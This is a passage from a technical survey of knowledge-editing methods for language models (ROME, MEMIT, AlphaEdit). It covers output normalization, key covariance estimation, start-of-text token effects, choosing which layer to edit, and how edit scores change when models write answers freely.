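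In the small block from the previous section, the output was $(1.76, -0.54)$ and the target was $(0, 2)$. With $d = 2$ and both gains equal to 1, the stream receives $(1.35, -0.41)$ before the edit and $(0, 1.41)$ after it. A target of $(0, 20)$ would also give $(0, 1.41)$.

For a small change $\delta m$, the change in the contribution is approximately

$$\delta c = \frac{\sqrt d}{|m|}\;\rho\odot\Big(\delta m - \frac{m^{T}\delta m}{|m|^2}\,m\Big)$$

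The bracket removes whatever part of $\delta m$ points along $m$, and what remains reaches the stream after rescaling.

ROME's formula still works if the program searches for the value before the normalization. The matrix then outputs $v_*$ exactly, and the search already accounts for the normalization. However, the length of $v_*$ no longer affects the model's output, and it can grow during the search. The gradient is always perpendicular to the vector being adjusted, so each plain gradient step makes that vector longer. A longer $v_*$ makes the update larger and increases leakage to other subjects without improving the edit. Rescaling $v_*$ to the length of the old output avoids this.

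Output normalization causes a problem if the program searches for a vector to add to the residual stream and then edits the down-projection to output that same vector. MEMIT does this when it finds one change to the stream at the last edited layer and edits each layer to produce a share of it. The normalization then distorts each share before the layer adds it to the stream. If a layer's desired total contribution $c_*$ lies on the ellipsoid, the down-projection should output a vector in the direction of $c_*$ divided entry by entry by $\rho$. The layer cannot produce a contribution off the ellipsoid.

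MEMIT still seems to work despite the mismatch. Kwon and colleagues ran it on OLMo-2-7B, and the settings they list include no adjustment for the normalization. After one batch of 1,000 edits with Wikipedia keys, efficacy was 89.1%, compared with 95.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 95.3% on Qwen3-8B. MEMIT remeasures the remaining gap before editing each layer, so later layers can make up for some of what earlier ones missed. The lower score on OLMo-2-7B may have other causes, since the three models differ in many other ways.

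Output normalization can also help an edit. Suppose the subject's key in a new context keeps its direction but has half its usual length. Llama's edited matrix then outputs half of $v_*$. In Gemma or OLMo 2, the normalization restores the contribution to full size.

How far an edit can change the residual stream varies from layer to layer because it depends on the gains of the MLP's output normalization. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that these gains change systematically with depth in OLMo 2. In Arcee's newer model, Trinity Large, they start training at $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). If a layer's gains are small compared with the length of the stream, no single edit there can change the stream's direction very much, and spreading the edit over several layers becomes more attractive.

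Finally, the key covariance $C$ no longer measures quite accurately how much an edit disturbs other tokens. ROME counts a shift in $m$ equally for every ordinary token, but the normalization divides by $|m|$, so the same shift has a larger effect on a token whose MLP output has a small norm. The formulas suggest that weighting each key in $C$ by $1/|m|^2$ would correct for most of this and keep the closed-form solution, but this would need testing. The normalization's gains need no correction, because they are the same for every token, and Kwon and colleagues prove that any fixed weighting of the outputs cancels out of ROME's solution.

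### The size of the key covariance

$C$ has one row and one column for each entry of the key. These are the sizes for one edited layer, with each number stored in 32 bits:

| Model | Entries in the key | Size of $C$ (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 164 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11,008 | 485 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12,288 | 604 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 822 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 1,074 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,504 | 1,850 |

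The covariance for one layer of Llama-3-8B takes five times as much memory as for GPT-2 XL but less than for GPT-J, although GPT-J is a smaller model than Llama-3-8B. A gated block has three matrices instead of two, and designers usually make it narrower to compensate. The key is four times as wide as the residual stream in GPT, 3.5 times in Llama-3-8B and about 2.7 times in Llama-2-7B, so a program shouldn't assume a factor of four. MEMIT on six layers of Llama-3.1-8B needs 4.9 GB for the covariances, or twice that if all six are held in the 64-bit precision that Kwon and colleagues use to solve for the edit.

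A model's published feed-forward width can be larger than the number of entries in the key. *Gemma 2* lists a feed-forward dimension of 28,672 for the 9-billion-parameter model, but that figure counts the gate and up-projections together, so the key has 14,336 entries. The parameter count confirms this, because feed-forward matrices with 28,672 hidden units would hold 12.9 billion parameters, and the model has only 8.3 billion outside the embeddings.

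A wider key also requires more text. With the usual 44 million tokens, Gupta and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B on one graphics card. They also tried collecting only about twice as many keys as a key has entries, which worked for both GPT models but was less reliable on Llama-2. Llama-2's keys were so strongly correlated that MEMIT sometimes could not invert its matrix for batches of up to ten facts, so they had to add a small stabilizing term. With ten times as many keys as entries, or roughly 110,000 tokens, results on Llama-2 were reliably close to those from the full 44 million. The same rule would give about 143,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Gupta and colleagues did not check whether such a small sample protects the model's general abilities.

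### Which text the keys come from

The architecture allows $C$ to be estimated from text other than Wikipedia. The choice of text matters more for newer models because their developers train them heavily on code, mathematics and conversation.

Kwon and colleagues generated the text that replaced Wikipedia in *Moir* by giving each model a single random token from its vocabulary and letting it continue for up to 256 tokens, sampling freely from its predictions. They repeated this 100,000 times without filtering the results, which produced 17 million tokens from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 24 million from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 million from Qwen3-8B. They computed the new $C$ from this text in the usual way. The Wikipedia baseline used 100,000 articles with about 55 million tokens, so a larger sample can't explain any advantage of the generated text.

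The random first token adds variety. When OLMo-2 started from its start-of-text token alone, more than 52% of its texts opened with the chat marker for an assistant's turn, and most of the samples the paper prints are worked problems, refusals and polite explanations. With a random token in front, no single opening token appeared in more than 0.66% of texts.

With AlphaEdit, only Qwen3-8B gained much on GSM8K from the new $C$. The scores of the other two models hardly changed. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent, after 20,000 CounterFact edits made in one batch:

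| Model | Unedited | Wikipedia keys | Self-generated keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 10.9 | 79.9 |

Weaker edits could explain part of Qwen's advantage. At 10,000 edits, efficacy on Qwen was 47.4% with self-generated keys and 62.0% with Wikipedia keys. (Efficacy here is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, a stricter test than CounterFact's usual comparison of two probabilities.) However, this explanation fails when AlphaEdit applies edits one after another. After 5,000 such edits, the scores with Wikipedia keys and then with self-generated keys were:

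| Model | Efficacy | Specificity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 72.5 → 85.2 | 60.5 → 45.1 | 73.9 → 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 → 78.4 | 53.6 → 43.3 | 66.4 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4 → 85.3 | 57.3 → 36.9 | 0.2 → 56.5 |

Qwen's edits were slightly more successful with self-generated keys, and it still kept much more of its mathematical ability. But specificity fell by 10 to 20 points in all three models, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' claim that their method does not sacrifice editing quality. Specificity probably fell because Wikipedia is full of the kind of people and places that appear in CounterFact. Text with more code and chat protects mathematics better but neighbouring facts less well.

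After a batch of 2,000 MEMIT edits, all three models scored higher on GSM8K with the new keys than with the old ones. The score was 48.3% instead of 35.1% on OLMo-2, 37.5% instead of 4.0% on Llama-3.1, and 84.7% instead of 78.7% on Qwen3. By 5,000 edits, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 solved almost no problems with either set of keys.

OLMo-2's training data are public, so the researchers could also build $C$ from the model's actual pretraining mixture, which is 95.4% web text and only 0.1% Wikipedia. With this $C$, the model scored 48.5% on GSM8K after 2,000 MEMIT edits, practically the same as with self-generated text. A sample of the training mixture may therefore work as well, but this option isn't available for Llama or Qwen. It is unexplained why AlphaEdit with Wikipedia keys ruins Qwen's mathematics but not Llama's or OLMo-2's. At 5,000 batch edits, efficacy was 80.9% on Qwen, 45.8% on OLMo-2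 and 52.0% on Llama-3.1, so the difference may be partly because Qwen received stronger edits.

### The start-of-text token

The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, and its activations differ from those of any later token. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how far the keys in GPT-2 XL's edited layer lie from their common centre in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The average distance was 0.58 for first tokens and 13.9 for later tokens. Different words at the start of a prompt therefore have almost the same key, so an edit built on such a key would probably affect the first word of nearly any prompt.

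This explains why the inconsistent keys in ROME's original code were harmless for most facts but disastrous for a few, nearly all of which had one-word subjects at the start of their prompts. ROME averaged its key over prompts with random openings, which moved the subject to later positions, but the code combined this average with the key from the bare prompt, where the subject came first. The denominator averaged 0.04 for these facts and 9.6 for ordinary ones. One such edit could raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 69 to about 26,000.

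Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, but the edit usually fails for these subjects on the bare prompt, because their real key there is very different from the averaged one. Efficacy on them was 5.2% for GPT-2 XL and 30.6% for GPT-J. It rose to 100% for both when Yang and colleagues put a random opening in front of the test prompts too.

Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 avoid the problem because their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, put a special start-of-text token before every prompt, so the subject is never in the first position. After Yang and colleagues removed that token, edits with the original code made all three models collapse on the same subjects as the GPT models.

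An editing program must therefore treat the start token the same way when it computes the key, searches for the value, collects $C$ and tests the result. It must also place the token before each random opening, not between the opening and the subject. Gemma 3 needs the token too, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* warns that users must add it explicitly and that typing its name as text doesn't work. Qwen's tokenizers add no start token by default, so a subject that opens a bare prompt may be as exposed as in GPT-2, though Yang and colleagues did not test Qwen. In normal chat use, the chat format's markers come before the user's text and fill the first position.

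A separate set of 21 CounterFact edits makes Llama-2 collapse. Their subjects all end in a period, and the same edits do not harm Mistral or Llama-3. Using consistent keys prevents this collapse too, but Yang and colleagues did not find its cause.

### Published settings

Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) used both ROME and MEMIT on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Navigating the Dual Facets*. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a single edit with either method changed the average score across eight general benchmarks by at most 0.2 points.

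Kwon and colleagues give the fullest recent settings. They use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit: 3 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B (the same layer numbers as in GPT-J), 9 to 14 in OLMo-2-7B and 12 to 17 in Qwen3-8B. For MEMIT, they search for each value in 25 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5, and weight the key covariance $C$ by 15,000, as for GPT-J. They load the models in 16-bit precision but accumulate $C$ in 32-bit and compute the edit in 64-bit.

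AlphaEdit's eigenvalue threshold is harder to carry over. The eigenvalues of $C$ grow with the square of the keys' length, so a fixed threshold of 0.01 protects more in some models than in others. Kwon and colleagues tried four thresholds between 0.0005 and 0.02 and used held-out data to choose the best one for each model.

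## Which layer should be edited, and does causal tracing tell you?

Causal tracing only weakly predicts the best layer to edit. Trying the edit at every layer shows directly which one works best, and can take less computing time than tracing.

### The layers used in GPT

Some papers number layers from 1 and others from 0. Meng and colleagues counted from 1 when they reported editing layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is layer 17 counting from 0. ROME's usual layer in GPT-J is 6 counting from 1 and 5 counting from 0. All layer numbers below count from 0, including MEMIT's layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

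Layer 17 is more than a third of the way up GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, while layer 5 is less than a fifth of the way up GPT-J's 28, so there is no common relative depth to use when choosing which layer to edit in another model.

Meng and colleagues' tracing and trial edits both pointed to layer 17, but only on average over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two methods also agree on individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring MLP outputs five layers at a time, and then edited each fact with ROME at each of nine layers. For many facts the trace peaked outside the range that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 0 to 2 or 15 to 19.

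Edits did not work better at layers with a larger tracing effect, as they would if a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 5, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

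The first of these figures overstates how much the choice of layer matters. Hase and colleagues measured success by how far an edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so most of the variation must lie between the last layer and all the others. Edits at the last layer fail because ROME changes the vector at the subject's last token, and there is no later layer whose attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt.

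Scores on paraphrases vary more, which makes them a fairer test of tracing. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of that variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The result was much the same on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effect was confined to a few layers. Hase and colleagues found the closest link between tracing and edit success, with tracing adding about 3 points, when they fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer even with noise on the subject, as in the tracing experiment.

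Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. It can do this by adding enough to the residual stream to outweigh an old fact that the model built up over several other layers. ROME's value search will usually find a large enough addition, even if the old fact did not come from the edited layer.

### Layer 1 or layer 5 in Llama?

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested every layer of Llama-3-8B instead of using causal tracing. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at each of the 32 layers and ranked the layers by the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, ranked highest. At that layer, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 98.05% for generalization and 85.73% for specificity. MEMIT had the same efficacy and generalization, with 85.61%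 specificity.

The comparison between the two methods is unreliable. Both rows of scores reappear exactly in the paper's results for tuning MEMIT in batches of 1,024 edits, where they are labeled as two settings of MEMIT, so some of the labels are presumably wrong. The case for layer 1 doesn't depend on those rows, because the paper plots the scores for each layer separately, and ROME and MEMIT follow almost the same curve.

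Yoon and colleagues found layer 1 best for Llama-2-7B too. This contradicted Yao and colleagues, who had recommended layer 5 for Llama-2 in 2023.

Both choices are defensible, because the best layer depends on the facts and on the score, and the layers around it do almost as well. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried the layers of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B one by one, using ROME with consistent keys. These were the best layers in Llama-2-7B on three of their five datasets:

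| Dataset | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | All measures combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| zsRE | 10 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| WikiBio (biographical sentences) | 13 | not measured | 23 | 16 |

Depending on the dataset, the combined score also includes either questions that require reasoning from the new fact or the fluency of the model's text. It is highest at layer 3 on CounterFact and at layer 7 on zsRE, which tests the model with questions. Layer 5 is a reasonable compromise between the two. For longer biographical statements, neither layer 1 nor layer 5 looks like the best choice.

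The differences between good layers are often small. On CounterFact paraphrases, Llama-2's layer 15 scored 82.0% and layer 6 scored 80.2%. In Gemma-3-12B, layer 8 had the higher efficacy on a tenth of the CounterFact facts, and layer 35 had the higher efficacy on the other nine tenths. On those nine tenths, layer 8 scored 99.4% and layer 35 scored 100%.

An edit at layer 1 may also leak to other people who share the subject's surname. By that layer, attention has had only two chances to bring the earlier words of a name into its last token, so the key for "Michael Jordan" may still resemble the keys for other people called Jordan. CounterFact would hardly reveal this, because its specificity prompts are about subjects that share the old answer, and few of those will share a surname with the edited subject. Yoon and colleagues did not test namesakes, so the risk is plausible but unconfirmed.

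A standard trace would have been unlikely to identify layer 1 as the one to edit. Researchers who trace MLPs restore a window of several layers and credit the effect to the middle layer. Near the bottom of the network, part of the window is cut off, so fewer layers are restored. With a window of ten, the score for layer 0 reflects five restored layers and the score for layer 4 reflects ten, which favours layer 4. When Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the peak for many facts moved from layer 4 towards layer 0.

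### Tracing against random layers and gradients

Even if tracing fails for single facts, it could still be useful for choosing one layer for the whole model, and one layer is nearly enough. Datta and colleagues tried every layer and compared the best fixed layer with the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the fixed layer's efficacy was 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama-2 and 100% in Gemma 3, against 100% with a separate layer for each fact. The gap was wide only on WikiBio, where it reached 7.6 points in Gemma 3. These gaps overstate what a real method could gain by choosing a layer for each fact, because the best of dozens of results is partly luck.

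This gives little reason to choose a new layer for every fact. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) does so by looking for the layer whose first MLP matrix responds most strongly to the fact, then editing that layer and its two neighbours. The paper's formula does not include the gate used in Llama's MLPs, so anyone applying it to Llama would have to decide which vector to measure. Activation sizes may also differ between layers for reasons unrelated to the fact.

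To choose one layer per model, Datta and colleagues compared tracing with random choice and with a gradient method of their own. These are the results on zsRE, in percent, where the random rows average three layers:

| Model | Layer chosen by | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.7 | 74.7 | 96.1 |
| | Random choice | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 |
| | Gradients | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
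| Llama-2-7B | Tracing | 95.9 | 88.6 | 99.2 |
| | Random choice | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 |
| | Gradients | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Tracing | 85.8 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| | Random choice | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| | Gradients | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 |

Tracing did better than chance in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2, mainly on paraphrases, so it gives some information about where edits work. But it missed the best layer even in GPT-2 XL, the model for which Meng and colleagues developed it. In Datta and colleagues' sweep, layer 17, which Meng and colleagues had edited, had the highest paraphrase score on zsRE, 88.4%. Datta and colleagues' trace led to a different layer, which scored 74.7%, so two groups can evidently trace the same model and choose different layers.

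The gradient method gives each layer $l$ the score

$$S_l=\sum_i \big(\nabla_{l}\,\ell(q_i, o_i)\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{l}\,\ell(q_i, o_i^{*})$$

Here $\ell(q_i,o_i)$ is the model's loss on prompt $q_i$ with the old answer, $\ell(q_i,o_i^{*})$ is its loss with the new answer, and $\nabla_l$ is the gradient with respect to the MLP weights of layer $l$. The method discards layers with extreme scores and picks the highest-scoring layer that remains. On GPT-2 XL it ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

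Datta and colleagues justify the score by showing that when it is high, a small gradient step is enough to make the new answer more probable. ROME doesn't take gradient steps, so the proof has little bearing on the size of its updates. A high score also means that a step towards the new answer makes the old one more probable too, which is an odd property to want in an edit. The case for the method therefore depends on its results, which show a trade-off in Gemma 3. It scored 17.6 points higher than tracing on paraphrases but 16.8 points lower on specificity, so anyone who cares most about leaving other facts alone would prefer the traced layer.

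Gemma 3 is also unusual because its best layer for zsRE paraphrases was 40 out of 48, whereas Llama-2's was 6 out of 32. The normalization after Gemma's MLPs may contribute, since it limits how much an edit can add at each layer, but Datta and colleagues did not look into the cause.

### Early attention in Qwen

For Qwen, tracing raises a more basic doubt about whether an MLP is the right place to edit at all. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 models from the GPT, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Four are DeepSeek-R1 distillations, meaning Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model, R1. For each model, the researchers took 100 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly and ran three experiments at the subject's last token.

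Choe and colleagues used ordinary causal tracing for their restoration experiment. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the strongest effect. In Qwen and the Qwen-based distillations, early attention also had a strong effect. They conclude that attention matters more than the MLPs there, although their results for the whole Qwen family show that both contribute.

In the severing experiment they froze one attention part or MLP in its corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done, and measured how much less it then helped to restore a clean residual-stream vector. These are the reductions, in percent, for the layer where each kind of effect was most concentrated:

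| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

By this measure the MLPs dominate in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where restoring it had helped so much.

Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the many routes information can take through attention. If one attention layer fails, another can still fetch the same information from earlier tokens. An MLP processes each token separately, so severing it directly removes its contribution.

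Another possible explanation, which would matter more for editing, is that early attention identifies the subject and the MLPs then retrieve facts about it. Restoring attention in a corrupted run would supply the missing identity, and the later MLPs could then retrieve the fact. In the severing experiment, the restored vector may already contain the identity, so corrupted attention would do little harm while corrupted MLPs would do a great deal. Both results would then be correct, and the MLPs would still be a sensible place to write a new fact.

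The third experiment, knockout, doesn't distinguish between these accounts. Choe and colleagues set the attention or MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were close in meaning to words that appear alongside the subject on Wikipedia. Blocking early MLPs lowered the count sharply in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and blocking early attention did so in the Qwen models. The Qwen result would be expected if early attention stores facts, but also if it only identifies the subject, because blocking it would deprive the MLPs above it of the input they need.

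Another result counts against the simplest version of the second account, in which early attention only joins the parts of a long name. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with 100 single-token subjects, which have no parts to join, and Qwen's early attention still had a strong effect. However, a token can also attend to itself, so attention may process a single-token name in some useful way before the MLPs receive it.

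Results also varied within model families. GPT-2 Large showed a strong effect of early attention, and Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout experiment, unlike Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP widths, numbers of attention heads, attention types and vocabulary sizes, and none of these separated the two groups. Each model was tested on only 100 facts it happened to know, so a few facts with very large effects could shift an average. However, a larger trace supports the main finding. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts and found strong effects both for attention in roughly layers 1 to 5 and for MLPs in the middle layers.

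### Do MLP edits work on Qwen anyway?

They do, judging by the scores that Liu, Wang and colleagues report for existing methods. Their own method, IntAttn-Edit, treats the last matrix of the attention part as a second linear store. It uses the vector that enters this matrix as the key and applies the same least-squares formula as MEMIT. It multiplies the MLP update by $1-\alpha$ and the attention update by $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is attention's share of the total effect in the trace. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B, so even in Qwen the MLPs accounted for most of the effect.

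These are the efficacy scores on zsRE, in percent, after batches of three sizes:

| Model | Method | 100 edits | 300 edits | 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT (MLPs only) | 95.4 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| | AlphaEdit (MLPs only) | 96.9 | 95.0 | 86.9 |
| | IntAttn-Edit (MLPs and attention) | 97.0 | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT (MLPs only) | 91.7 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| | AlphaEdit (MLPs only) | 85.1 | 73.2 | 57.5 |
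| | IntAttn-Edit (MLPs and attention) | 92.7 | 87.8 | 86.2 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit did better on Qwen than on Mistral at every batch size. They should have done worse if recall through attention made MLP edits ineffective. Kwon and colleagues also report high efficacy with MEMIT on the newer Qwen3-8B.

Editing attention as well as the MLP layers added 1.0 to 2.5 points over MEMIT on Qwen and 1.0 to 3.5 points on Mistral. The gain was no larger in the model where causal tracing gave attention three times the share it had in the other. AlphaEdit beat the combined method on Qwen at 300 edits, although the paper claims that the combined method has the highest efficacy at every batch size.

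Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that MLP edits leave remnants of the old fact in the attention weights. These could resurface when someone asks about the fact indirectly. After 100 edits to Qwen, MEMIT scored 53.9% on questions that require a further step of reasoning and the combined method scored 55.0%, so editing attention helped a little there too. Specificity was poor for both. Only 32.6% of predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same with MEMIT and 34.4% with the combined method. Mistral's figures were almost identical, which suggests that the problem has little to do with where Qwen recalls its facts.

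Qwen's early attention could still affect which MLP is best to edit. If attention in layers 1 to 5 prepares the subject's vector, the key at layer 1 may be incomplete, and Llama's best layer would be a poor choice for Qwen. Liu, Wang and colleagues edited MLPs in layers 4 to 8 of Qwen2.5-7B and did not compare other ranges.

### Choosing a layer in a new model

Trial edits don't have to take longer than tracing. On one graphics card, Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours to edit 652 facts at eight layers of GPT-J, and about twelve hours to trace the same facts. At that speed, editing 100 facts at each of 31 layers would take a little under five hours. Here is a practical procedure for a new model.

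1. **Collect the key covariances from a small sample.** A sweep needs a separate $C$ for every layer. For Llama-3-8B, all 32 take up 26 GB. Ten keys per entry, the amount that worked reliably in Gupta and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, should be enough for the sweep. The final edits can use a larger sample.

2. **Choose about 100 facts that the model knows**, of the kind that the real edits will change. Datta and colleagues used between 30 and 120. The best layer for short facts may not suit long statements.

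3. **Edit each fact separately at every layer except the last**, restoring the original weights each time. To save time, try every third layer first and then fill in around the best ones. If even that is too expensive, the gradient score can provide a shortlist.

4. **Compare efficacy, generalization and specificity together.** Efficacy alone hardly distinguishes the layers. Specificity alone can favour a layer where the edit does nothing, and in GPT-2 XL it was highest at the very last layer on all five of Datta and colleagues' datasets. Add some prompts about other subjects with the same last word, especially if a very low layer is in the lead.

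5. **Treat small differences as ties.** With 100 facts, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. Among tied layers, prefer one whose neighbours also score well, and confirm the choice on new facts.

6. **Repeat the comparison under realistic conditions** if the model will receive many edits. For MEMIT or AlphaEdit, test whole ranges of layers, since the best single layer doesn't determine the best range.

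7. **Consider the attention matrices only if no MLP layer works well.** Tracing is useful at this point, because it can show whether attention at the subject's last token has a strong effect and in which layers.

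## How good are the edits on Llama, Mistral and other dense models?

Single ROME edits work about as well on Llama models as on GPT-J when researchers use the same facts and the same scoring for both. Published scores still differ widely, largely because papers count success in different ways. (The models in this section are dense, meaning that every token uses all of the weights.)

### The same test on GPT-J and Llama

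*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) compares several editors on GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using false facts built from the Wikidata database. An edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. These are ROME's scores, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Test | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit's own prompt | 99.2 ± 0.5 | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.4 ± 0.4 |
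| The subject under another name | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 74.6 ± 2.2 |
| Questions that require reasoning from the new fact | 29.2 ± 2.4 | 35.1 ± 2.4 | 34.5 ± 2.5 |
| Other facts about the subject left unchanged | 37.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.2 | 41.9 ± 1.2 |

The differences in the first two rows are within the noise. On the reasoning questions, the Llama models scored five to six points higher than GPT-J after editing, but they were already ahead before it. The edits raised the score by 10.6 points on GPT-J, 8.9 on Llama-2 and 11.7 on Llama-3.

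The differences in the last row clearly exceed the noise, and the scores are poor for all three models. After an edit, each model changed more than half of its answers to other questions about the same subject. For example, after an edit changed Jean Smart's occupation from voice actor to cello teacher, Llama-2 also changed her birthplace from Seattle to a town in the Czech Republic. CounterFact doesn't detect this kind of damage because its specificity prompts are about other subjects. ROME tends to cause it because a question about Smart's birthplace produces nearly the same key as one about her job.

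The models ranked in the same order on a second dataset, of recent facts, where edits left 37.3% of the subject's other facts unchanged in GPT-J, 47.2% in Llama-3 and 53.1% in Llama-2. On zsRE, the three scores were between 47.1% and 50.7%, and GPT-J and Llama-3 were too close to separate. The clearest difference on zsRE was between the two Llama models when the question used another name for the subject. Llama-3 gave the new answer 46.4% of the time, GPT-J 40.0% and Llama-2 33.2%. If the gate made editing harder, both Llama models should have done worse than GPT-J, but only Llama-2 did.

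A larger and newer comparison supports this. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 10,000 separate ROME edits to each of three models, with the original weights restored each time. Efficacy was 99.7% on GPT-2 XL and 99.9% on both GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. The edits also lowered the probability of the correct answer on prompts they should not affect, by an average of 4.8 percentage points on GPT-2 XL, 5.5 on GPT-J and 5.3 on Llama-3.

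For Qwen3 the picture is less even. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, ran ROME on two GPT models and two Qwen3 models. These are the CounterFact results, in percent:

| Model | Edit's own prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 46.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-J | 99.2 | 83.8 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.8 | 39.4 | 98.8 |
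| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 | 46.1 | 99.6 |

On the edit's own prompt, each token of the new answer must be the model's top prediction. For the other two scores, the expected token only has to be among the top five. ROME generalized far better on GPT-J than on Qwen3-8B, but GPT-2 XL, which like GPT-J has no gate, scored about the same as Qwen3-8B. On UniEdit, a dataset of facts from many fields, GPT-J did no better than Qwen3-8B on paraphrases and other related questions (64.7% against 64.9%).

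AlphaEdit's paraphrase scores on CounterFact also suggest a weakness in Qwen3. They were about 63% on both GPT models, but 37.3% on Qwen3-1.7B and 45.0% on Qwen3-8B.

### What happens when the model writes its own answer

High scores on these tests do not guarantee that an edited model will answer questions correctly. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the same edits in two ways. One was the usual method, and in the other the model wrote freely and GPT-4o-mini judged whether its answer was correct. They used the corrected ROME code and made one edit at a time. They tested on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, their own collection of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. The QAEdit edits correct answers that the model had got wrong.

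In this table, the first number in each pair is the usual score and the second is the score for free writing, both in percent:

| Model | Dataset | Edit's own prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | zsRE | 96.4 → 74.1 | 81.1 → 65.6 |
| | CounterFact | 99.6 → 83.6 | 45.2 → 42.0 |
| | QAEdit | 95.5 → 58.5 | 74.4 → 41.1 |
| Mistral-7b | zsRE | 75.7 → 60.8 | 71.7 → 57.3 |
| | CounterFact | 96.5 → 86.6 | 46.6 → 48.8 |
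| | QAEdit | 84.5 → 55.5 | 73.5 → 43.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | zsRE | 99.6 → 82.0 | 97.1 → 78.9 |
| | CounterFact | 99.9 → 87.7 | 42.2 → 49.1 |
| | QAEdit | 98.7 → 69.1 | 86.5 → 57.0 |

On the edit's own prompt, ROME lost between 10 and 37 points. Some newer methods lost far more. For example, WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, fell from 99.8% to 21.6% on QAEdit with Llama-2. ROME did less damage to unrelated facts, and between 84% and 96% of the answers about them stayed the same even when the model wrote freely.

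One cause of the inflated scores is teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counting as one token. An edited model that would answer "Albert Einstein" gets the first token wrong, but the program then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The model scores 67% because it predicts two of the three tokens correctly, even though the answer it would write on its own is wrong.

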